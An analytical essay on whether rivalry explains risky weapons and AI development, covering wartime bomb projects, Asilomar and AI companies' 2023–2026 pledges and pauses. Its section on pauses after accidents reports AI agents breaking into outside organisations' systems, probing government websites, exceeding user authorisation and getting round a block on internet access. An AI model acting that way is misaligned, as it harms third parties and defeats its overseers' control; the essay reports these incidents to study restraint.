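In a 2008 experiment on climate change, Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student 40 euros. Over ten rounds, the students could pay part of this into a common fund. If the fund did not reach 120 euros by the end, there was a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance that everyone in the group would lose whatever they had left.

A student who paid a fair share of 20 euros would keep the other 20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, each student would keep an average of 36 euros at a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, 20 euros at 50 per cent and 4 euros at 90 per cent. None of the ten groups at 10 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50 per cent and five of ten at 90 per cent.

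These students did respond to the size of the danger. But half of the groups facing the highest risk failed, even though success would have left their members with five times as much on average as paying nothing. They only had to share a cost fairly, with no prize for being first and no suspicion that another player wanted to dominate them, yet many waited for others to pay.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) ran an experiment in which groups had to contribute enough to prevent a catastrophe. Groups usually contributed enough when they knew the exact amount required, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only the range in which it lay. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made much less difference.

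If a group knows that it needs exactly 120 euros to prevent a disaster and has 118, the next 2 euros save everyone. If the target could be anywhere between 80 and 160, those 2 euros reduce the chance of disaster by only 2.5 percentage points, and each member may prefer to keep them. AI developers are closer to the second case, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be, or how careless its makers, before a catastrophe becomes likely. Evidence about where the danger begins might therefore do more to restrain them than evidence that the catastrophe would be worse than they thought.

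## What weapons scientists did once the rival had fallen behind

Players in the race experiments always had a rival. A few historical cases, in which the rival turned out to be far behind, provide a rough test of whether race incentives are enough to explain why people build dangerous weapons. If people build a weapon because they fear a rival, they should slow down when they learn that the fear was groundless. If they carry on, they must have had other reasons or found another rival. We can't estimate how often either happens from a handful of famous cases, partly because historians have little to write about when a weapon was never built.

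### The Manhattan Project without a German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so it was reasonable to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that German bombs might fall on the United States in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German work and assumed the Germans knew as much as he did. The warning also suited him, since he wanted the American project to go faster.

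By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, answered that the Allies could not accept this as final while there was a definite possibility that it was wrong. He had a point, since agents could have missed a bomb project, but their failure to find one was still evidence against it. Suppose an official had put the chance of a large German project at 50 per cent, and believed that agents would have a 90 per cent chance of noticing one. When they noticed nothing, he should have lowered his estimate to about 9 per cent. With Hitler as the enemy, that chance was still a good reason to keep working, though a weaker one than before.

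Firmer evidence came in November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test, when an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos searched German papers in Strasbourg. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called the papers "irrefutable" proof that Germany had no atomic weapons. He was less certain at the time, and Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the Allies had captured the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945.

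J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed up the project than after Germany surrendered.

Joseph Rotblat was the only wartime scientist to leave Los Alamos for moral reasons, according to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history. His fear of Germany had helped to start the British bomb project, but he asked to leave when he learned that the Germans had given up theirs, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", he asks why his colleagues stayed. The table sorts the reasons he gives.

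| Reason for staying | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|
| They wanted to see whether their calculations were right | Self-interest, loosely |
| The bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan | Sincere belief that the work was right |
| Taking a stand might harm their careers | Self-interest |
| Other people should decide how to use their work | None of the five closely |

Curiosity was the reason Rotblat heard most often for staying on the bomb project. Satisfying it is a private reward, though a different one from money, status or power. Many of these scientists said they should debate the bomb's use only after testing it. They may have sincerely believed this, but waiting also let them finish the experiment before facing an argument that might have stopped them.

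Rotblat thought the scientists who gave the first three reasons were a minority. Most of their colleagues, in his view, had no moral scruples about the project and were content to let others decide how the bomb would be used. Their attitude is hard to place among the explanations in this report, because they considered the question someone else's and neither persuaded themselves that the bomb was harmless nor claimed that they had to win.

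The table doesn't include race incentives, but the Soviet Union was another possible rival. In March 1944, Groves remarked at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat was shocked, yet he stayed for another nine months. He told a correspondent for The New York Review of Books that he left because of the news about Germany, not this remark. In a passage quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he had doubted for some time that Germany could finish first, but kept working because there was a small chance it had found a shortcut.

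Security officers made it harder for other scientists to follow Rotblat's example. They had a file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Their chief admitted that the file was worthless but forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving. Rotblat said instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. In Bénabou's model of denial, people find it easier to face bad news when their colleagues do, but Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos could not see that he had done so.

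Rotblat's essay is weak evidence about other people's motives. He wrote it forty years later, after decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons, and drew on conversations he had before announcing his departure and long afterwards. His own motives may have been mixed too. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Brown (2025) calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than the essay suggests, though "no less noble". Rotblat admitted that he might do the same again in a similar war.

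The war with Japan is a bigger obstacle to treating the project as a test. Germany's defeat ended the danger of a German bomb, but American soldiers were still dying in the Pacific. A physicist who had joined to deter Hitler could sincerely stay to help end the war, even though this meant using the bomb against a country that had none. The case shows that people did not need to fear a rival bomb to keep working, but not what they would have done in peacetime.

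### Objecting without stopping

Documents from 1945 avoid the problem of hindsight. On 11 June, a committee of scientists at the Chicago laboratory advised the government on the political consequences of the bomb. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that the danger of a German bomb had been the "main motivation" for American scientists to start work on so large a scale, and that they themselves had lived in "constant apprehension" of it until the last day of the war in Europe. They seem to have known less about Germany than Groves did, so their fear in the winter of 1944–45 was probably an honest mistake.

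The fear had gone by June, but Franck and colleagues did not ask anyone to stop work. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island in front of other nations, and then seek an international agreement. They predicted that without one, a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. If a race could not be avoided, they thought America should delay it until the country had built a substantial stock of bombs.

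Leo Szilard, a member of the committee who had been among the first to press for an American bomb, went further in July. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) stated that with Germany's defeat the danger of an atomic attack during the war "is averted". Szilard and 69 colleagues asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the full terms of surrender and had refused them. They accepted that Truman might then have to use it, and they did not ask him to end the project.

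These scientists had good reason to fear for their careers. Officials later drew up lists of the signers, marked each "Important" or "Not Important", and in many cases noted when their employment had ended. Gene Dannen, who put Szilard's petition online, infers that the lists were used to punish the signers. The Chicago laboratory had finished most of its share of the work by 1945, so its staff probably had more time than their colleagues at Los Alamos to worry about the consequences.

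### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The first years of peace offer better evidence for race incentives. A hydrogen bomb, or "Super", uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and can be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. American scientists had studied the idea since 1942, but the work had a low priority. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several scientists and politicians called for a crash programme to build the Super.

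The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. None of the eight members at the meeting endorsed the programme. Six wrote in the majority opinion (General Advisory Committee, 1949) that a super bomb "should never be produced" and might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing" and suggested inviting every country to join a pledge not to build one.

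The advisers gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield.

The main argument against restraint was that the Soviets would build a hydrogen bomb anyway. Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, had written to Fermi as early as October 1945 that if such a bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". By 1949, the advocates believed that restraint would at best make America a second-class power. The General Advisory Committee answered that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from developing their own, and that if the Soviets used theirs, America could retaliate about as effectively with atomic bombs as with hydrogen bombs. Fermi and Rabi thought that another country's test could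 very probably be detected from a distance.

The advocates thought a country that held back while its rival went ahead might lose everything, but the committee thought it would lose little. If the committee was right, America could hold back without losing much, even if the replacement excuse was true and the Soviets would have built the bomb anyway.

Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. By one well-known account, he asked whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

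A special Soviet group led by the physicist Igor Tamm had been working on a hydrogen bomb since June 1948, according to sakharov.space's *Cold War. Hydrogen Bomb*. Andrei Sakharov, a member of the group, had twice turned down offers to leave pure physics, but wrote that in 1948 "I was no longer given a choice". The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) recounts that the spy Klaus Fuchs had also given the Soviets information about American research.

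Truman's decision may still have hurried the Soviets. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) records that a Soviet committee met within four days of his directive to discuss how to advance the work, and that the government ordered a fuller programme on 26 February. The table gives the main events.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| June 1948 | Low-priority research | Tamm's group begins work |
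| August 1949 | | First atomic bomb test |
| January–February 1950 | Truman's directive | Government resolution |
| November 1952 | First superbomb test, 10 megatons | |
| August 1953 | | Bomb using some fusion, a few hundred kilotons |
| March 1954 | Superbomb that aircraft could carry, 15 megatons | |
| November 1955 | | First true superbomb, a few megatons |

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed America's second weapons laboratory, later asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he assumed that the Soviets would have ignored America's restraint, and that America would have begun a crash programme after their test of August 1953. In the worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested a superbomb in November 1955, and America would have tested its own between two months before and five months after that.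 Building up a large stock takes years, so the gap would hardly have mattered. York thought it more likely that the Soviets would have needed until 1957 or 1958, because there would have been no American test in 1952 to show them that a much better design existed.

York also thought a much better result was possible, though he put the odds well below even. A few years' delay might have left the decision to Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been. York thought this chance was worth some risk. Sakharov, however, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. York, writing in the 1970s, could not consult Soviet archives, but his worst case already allowed for the Soviets carrying on.

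Race incentives explain the hydrogen bomb better than they explain the last months of the Manhattan Project, because work on the hydrogen bomb was slow until the Soviet Union tested a nuclear weapon and fast afterwards. They also explain Truman's support for the hydrogen bomb better than Teller's. Teller had wanted it since the early 1940s, when the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet test gave him a new argument for it.

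Some opponents changed sides after the decision. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had argued against the Super, later helped to build it. He said that somebody else would have done the work if he had refused, and that he might do more for disarmament from inside. Oppenheimer's account also shifted. At his 1954 loyalty hearing, he first said that the committee's opposition had not been unqualified and permanent. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that when the questioner read out the sentence saying a super bomb should never be produced, Oppenheimer conceded that this sentence opposed the programme itself. He was fighting to keep his security clearance, which is a reason to trust what he signed in 1949 over his later account of it.

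### The missile gap

Advocates of the hydrogen bomb were right that the Soviets were building one, but a few years later Americans raced to match Soviet missiles that hardly existed.

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets might have up to ten prototype intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1959. In August 1958, they thought the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. They had seen very few missiles and based their estimates largely on what Soviet factories might be able to produce. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians usually put the true number at about four.

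Several people gained from the high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and its intelligence officers gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funding, gave lower ones. John F. Kennedy and other Democrats accused Eisenhower's government of letting America fall behind. Khrushchev, who boasted that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages, gained a reputation for having a larger missile force without paying to build it.

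The services looked at much the same evidence, and each reached conclusions that supported its own budget, much as the students read the same lawsuit differently depending on whether they took the motorcyclist's or the driver's side. Unlike the students, though, officers were not assigned to their side at random, and some may have exaggerated knowingly. Some of the error was also honest, because before satellites nobody could photograph enough of the Soviet Union to show that it didn't have the missiles.

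America kept building missiles after officials disclosed in 1961 that it was not behind. In February, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, embarrassed the White House by telling reporters that there was no missile gap. Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles in March, and in October McNamara's deputy announced that America was well ahead. By 1967, the country had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 missiles for its submarines.

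In a speech that year, McNamara said that in 1961 he had to prepare for the forces the Soviets could build, and that with better information about their plans America would not have needed so large an arsenal. By this account, he made an honest error about the future. His fear had some basis, since the Soviets did overtake America in land-based missiles around 1970, but the American build-up was probably one of their reasons for doing so.

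The journalist David Halberstam told a less flattering story in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972). When White House advisers argued that fewer than half the planned missiles would be enough, McNamara agreed. He said he was asking for 950 because it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting "murdered". If the story is true, he was by then responding more to Congress than to the Soviet Union. McNamara did hold the Air Force to 1,000 of its main missile, the Minuteman, when some generals wanted several times as many, so learning that the Soviet Union was behind may have limited the build-up, though it did not reverse it.

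### A pause that rivals kept

Scientists have also agreed to hold back together. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing genes from one organism into the DNA of another. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses.

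The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, though they kept a ban on the most dangerous work. Many biologists had disliked the request to pause, but Berg later wrote that everybody had observed it. The committee included leaders of the field, such as Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who were giving up experiments of their own.

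The biologists had much less to lose by waiting than Truman thought he did. They might miss a discovery, but they did not expect a rival to conquer them. Armstrong and colleagues would call this low enmity. The delay was also short and covered only some experiments, so the biologists could do other work in the meantime.

The biologists' pause should have been harder to keep than a pause on the hydrogen bomb, because dozens of laboratories could do the experiments, while only two countries were close to a bomb. But the biologists knew one another, published in the same few journals, and in America mostly depended on the same government agency for money. Anyone who cheated risked losing their colleagues' respect and the grants that made the work worth doing.

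The cases also don't differ neatly in how easy cheating was to detect. A biologist could have done a forbidden experiment in secret, but would have had to publish it to get any credit. A superbomb test was hard to hide, and America still rejected a pledge that it could probably have checked. Catching a cheat helps only if the others can withstand being cheated for a while, and Truman's advisers disagreed about whether America could.

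The pause restrained scientists who wanted credit for their work, but secret programmes could ignore it. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up a hidden network of laboratories to apply the new genetics to biological weapons.

Biologists soon faced financial pressure as well. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and several groups were racing to copy the gene for insulin, which had a large potential market. In early 1977, one group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for the gene that the government had not yet certified as safe. Its members later said that they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

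## What AI companies promised and what they did

The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 did so together, for about seven months. AI companies have mostly made their promises separately and judged for themselves whether they kept them. They stopped keeping several promises once doing so put them at a disadvantage. In the second half of 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic held back to their own disadvantage after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

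### A promise to stand aside

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The charter's example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI was worried that a race late in development would leave no time for safety precautions.

OpenAI has never stopped competing with a rival in order to help it. It can say that no rival has qualified, because its charter left it to judge which projects were close enough to building AGI and careful enough about safety. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but an OpenAI leader who thinks Anthropic is behind, or no more careful than OpenAI, can decline to help it with a clear conscience.

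OpenAI's promise to stand aside was cheap to make in 2018. If, for example, its leaders saw a one-in-twenty chance of having to give up a project worth 1 billion dollars, the promise had an expected cost of 50 million dollars. By late 2025, investors valued the company at 500 billion dollars, so standing aside would have cost 10,000 times that amount.

The promise in OpenAI's charter would also have taken effect when it was hardest to keep. In the repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' game, promises to hold back are easiest to keep while AGI is still some way off, but the charter required no restraint early in the race and complete restraint near the end. We would expect race incentives to make such a promise fail even if the people who made it were sincere. We would expect the same from self-interest, so this case doesn't show which was at work.

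Altman restated OpenAI's aims in April in *Our principles* (2026). *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) compares them with the company's charter and finds that they focus less on AGI and more on who will hold power.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People who knew the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that it had never received anything near the promised fifth.

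The pledge would have taken up a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power every year, because it was based only on what the company had in mid-2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 four years later, the team's 20 units would have fallen from 20 per cent of the total to 2 per cent. Keeping the promise therefore probably would not have made OpenAI lose the race.

In the short run, though, chips were scarce, and the people building products could not use the ones the safety team was using. A manager who put off the team's requests could tell herself that she was not breaking the promise, since four years had not passed. She might have been protecting her own project, worrying about Google or deceiving herself about how soon the team would get its chips, but outsiders would have seen the same refusals in each case.

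### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what those models could do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

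Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It added that governments had not followed with rules of their own, that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security alone.

The argument about pace has some force. In the earlier example in which a careful firm brings the launch forward by one year, the total risk is 19.2 per cent with the firm in the race. If the firm then drops out, the launch still comes a year early and its rivals are certain to win, which raises the total risk to 22.2 per cent. A firm that wanted only to protect the world would therefore have a reason to break its promise.

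But this was just as true in 2023. A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do is useful only if the company will keep it when rivals carry on. Anthropic presumably understood this when it made the promise, but it changed its mind once it had far more to lose by pausing. We would expect this from motivated reasoning, although a company that had simply learned how slowly governments move would have done the same.

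A first-person account, *responsible scaling policy v3*, describes more modest hopes for such commitments. The hope was that if many companies adopted a precaution or agreed that it was important, governments would find it easier to require. According to the account, the commitments did not have to be "ironclad" for this to work. On that view, a pledge to pause had already failed in its main purpose if no government had copied it. Employees and legislators who had taken the pledge as a promise could reasonably disagree.

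Thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework, in addition to the policy, to satisfy SB 53, California's AI safety law, and that the company would give the state one submission and keep another "for real" if it had to.

### Scores for joint promises

Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined later. In 2025, researchers led by Jennifer Wang scored all sixteen on public evidence that they were keeping the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent.

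The companies did worst on protecting their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The average score on this commitment was 17 per cent, and eleven companies got zero. The scores may understate some companies' security, because a company with good security has reasons not to describe it in public. But more than three years after making the commitment, Anthropic decided that its own security was not good enough for its next model.

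In May 2024, sixteen companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more signed later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they had set. By December 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Writing a framework takes staff time but gives rivals almost no advantage, so fear of losing the race is a poor excuse for not producing one, and the lack of any penalty is a simpler explanation.

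Anthropic published a framework, but in February 2026 it made pausing depend on its lead over rivals. That condition is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for companies with close rivals.

### What the founders wrote in private

Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, claiming they had betrayed the charitable mission he helped fund. The case made public emails and a private diary from 2017, when the founders were arguing about whether to turn OpenAI into a business and who would run it.

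In September of that year, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He warned Musk that the structure they were discussing could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", although they had founded OpenAI partly to prevent an AGI dictatorship. He asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

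Brockman was also thinking about money. He wrote in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another entry, he wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit away from Musk. OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary out of context.

A diary is better evidence of motive than a press release because its writer does not expect investors or judges to read it. These entries show that at least one founder wanted to be very rich, but not how much he would have risked for it. People who hope to make a fortune can also believe in their work, and Brockman's worry about treating Musk unfairly suggests that money was not his only concern.

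The emails show that some of the founders feared what another would do with control of AGI, even though they said they had the same aim, worked in the same organisation and knew each other well. If colleagues could not settle this, it is not surprising that leaders of competing companies assume the worst of each other.

In May 2026, a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The court therefore did not decide whether the founders had broken their promises.

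### Pauses after accidents

Some of the restraint in 2026 followed a series of break-ins by AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main ones. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta had a similar accident in August. In September, Google admitted that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

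The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic did in the following months.

| When in 2026 | What the company held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models, for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| By the end of August | Anthropic: some higher-risk training, for several weeks | Claude's attacks on outside organisations |
| September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | More unauthorised acts by its agents |
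| 28 September | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Warnings from its own researchers |
| November | Anthropic: the start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward, for models it was preparing to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. According to Fortune (2026), the company brought in tools meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a model behaving worryingly, and to stop the work automatically if staff could not resolve the alert in that time.

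Anthropic started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before any of the public disclosures. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security targets before returning to its old job. This rule made it harder for a team to go back early because its product was falling behind.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. NDTV Profit reports that Altman and Brockman later described the "real competitive cost" of the pause, but outsiders cannot check how large it was.

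Withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra probably had a more visible cost, because OpenAI had planned to release it in October. But OpenAI could still sell the earlier Astra model, so it lost an improvement rather than its whole business. The new model sometimes went beyond what its users had authorised. Even a company that cared only about profit might hesitate to sell such a model, since customers could sue if the model broke into somebody's computers on their behalf.

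No law required any of these pauses, but they were not entirely voluntary. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, continuing as before would have risked another attack in full view of customers, journalists and governments. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that the companies cared about humanity. They are better evidence that the companies were not in outright denial, because a company that refused to believe bad news would have blamed the testing arrangements and continued training.

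### A letter, an essay and much agreement

In July, staff at AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Signing carried little risk for anyone whose colleagues were signing too, but the letter may still have made reckless speed less respectable. Bartling and Özdemir's experiment suggests that a norm against an action weakens the replacement excuse, the argument that someone else would do it anyway. Axios calls "pacing" a milder word than "pausing" and stresses that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

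In September, Amodei took up the same phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that safety work alone was not enough and that companies had to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Another was the attack on Hugging Face, an accident at a rival company, which he discussed as a warning of what more capable systems might do, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

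Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes Altman's quick reply to Amodei: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". This did not commit Altman to any particular speed, and he could expect OpenAI to lose less from a common slowdown than from slowing down alone. Rivals that agree to limit what they produce may also break antitrust law, so Amodei suggested that governments grant a limited exemption for cooperation on safety.

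Both companies promised to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic had already let METR examine internal data and interview staff between 12 August and 29 October, although such a visit could expose embarrassing facts or trade secrets. But according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which limited what the public could learn.

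### Six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the *pretraining* of its next model from November to January, or later if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. It can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), which cites the company's share prospectus.

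In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei announced a delay only after Anthropic's share listing on 19 November, which raised 81 billion dollars. Some readers wondered why he waited. The prospectus, however, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors and warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported.

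The prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason. Amodei's essay mentions improving alignment, but these reports of the filing do not. The difference matters because better security also protects Anthropic's own property, so a selfish company would pay for it if it thought a thief might otherwise take a model worth billions.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay. The rise does not show that investors thought the delay would cost Anthropic nothing, because the delay had been public for five weeks and, as Tech Trenches points out, funds tracking the MSCI indexes had to buy the shares that day.

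### What the delay cost

Anthropic's sales give a rough upper limit for the cost of the delay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that the company took in 16.8 billion dollars in the third quarter, 45 per cent more than in the quarter before. If the delay held back all of that growth by six of the quarter's 13 weeks, revenue would be lower by a factor of 1.45 to the power 6/13, or about 16 per cent. In a quarter like the third, that is 2.6 billion dollars.

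The true cost is probably much smaller, because Anthropic kept selling its existing models and releasing new ones. Tech Trenches notes that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before the share listing. Anthropic had about 131 billion dollars on hand, according to thezvi, so it could easily afford to wait. Its founders also have special shares that will largely keep them in control, so they have little reason to fear for their jobs.

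The delay hurts Anthropic's competitive position more than its finances. If Anthropic was three months ahead of a rival that kept working, a six-week delay would halve its lead. But OpenAI had been pausing too, and RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI stayed about the same, though rivals that had not paused could still gain on it.

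Even a full six-week stop would not slow progress much. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. If the company worked at double speed for 46 weeks of the year and stopped for six, it would make 1.77 times as much progress as at the old speed (2 × 46/52). It would have to stop for half the year to bring its annual progress back to the old level.

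UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports a note in which Amodei said Anthropic was continuing smaller research runs, which would make up some but not all of the lost time.

Staff moves may be a better sign that the company meant it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees were moving from teams that make models more capable to projects that include alignment. UA.News adds that dozens of engineers had already moved. A company can restart a training run in a day, but rebuilding a team takes longer, and employees would notice if the moves were a pretence.

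### How much restraint Anthropic would practise alone

Anthropic also began an experiment in which staff would wait 14 days after training each of its most advanced new models before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. They could still use it for safety work during that time. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, to keep AI from building its own successors too quickly.

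Comparing the two periods gives a rough measure of how much the race affects Anthropic's behaviour. The company was willing to wait alone for between 16 and 23 per cent of the time it wanted everyone to wait. We would expect this from a company that accepts a small disadvantage for the sake of safety but not a large one, since a company that put safety above all else might have adopted the whole period at once and one that cared only about winning would not have waited at all.

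Anthropic's business plan conflicts with the waiting period Amodei proposed. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it plans to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. The waiting period would slow that work. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, business professor David Hsu says the company is asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety may not keep up. As the race models show, a company can sincerely want to slow down while still pursuing such a plan.

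However, the company privately lobbied for weaker rules than his essay supported. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to stop a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state laws. After the leak, an Anthropic policy official promised to change the language on state laws, and Amodei argued in November that states should be free to go further than Congress.

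The change may have been a sincere correction. But Anthropic made it after critics had read the draft, so we cannot tell whether it would have made the change if they had not.

### OpenAI's new condition

Altman and Brockman published a statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safety methods improved. They wanted companies to prove that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new level. They also promised that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future.

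This promise resembles the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter. It requires nothing of OpenAI now, and the company will have to keep it, if ever, just when superintelligence seems within reach. OpenAI will presumably judge for itself whether people are about to lose control. Tech Trenches complains that the statement sets no numerical threshold or timetable and names no body to enforce it.

OpenAI will also publish its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well they predict text. This may hurt the company sooner than other parts of the plan, because rivals could learn from the figures. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that OpenAI hopes publishing them will provide a common yardstick for progress. But companies calculate perplexity in different ways, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded, so nobody can yet compare their figures reliably.

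OpenAI was fairly open about wanting shared rules so that careful companies would not end up "at a competitive disadvantage", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Race models describe this problem, but a company that simply disliked losing money to careless rivals would want the same rules.

### What we should have expected in the autumn

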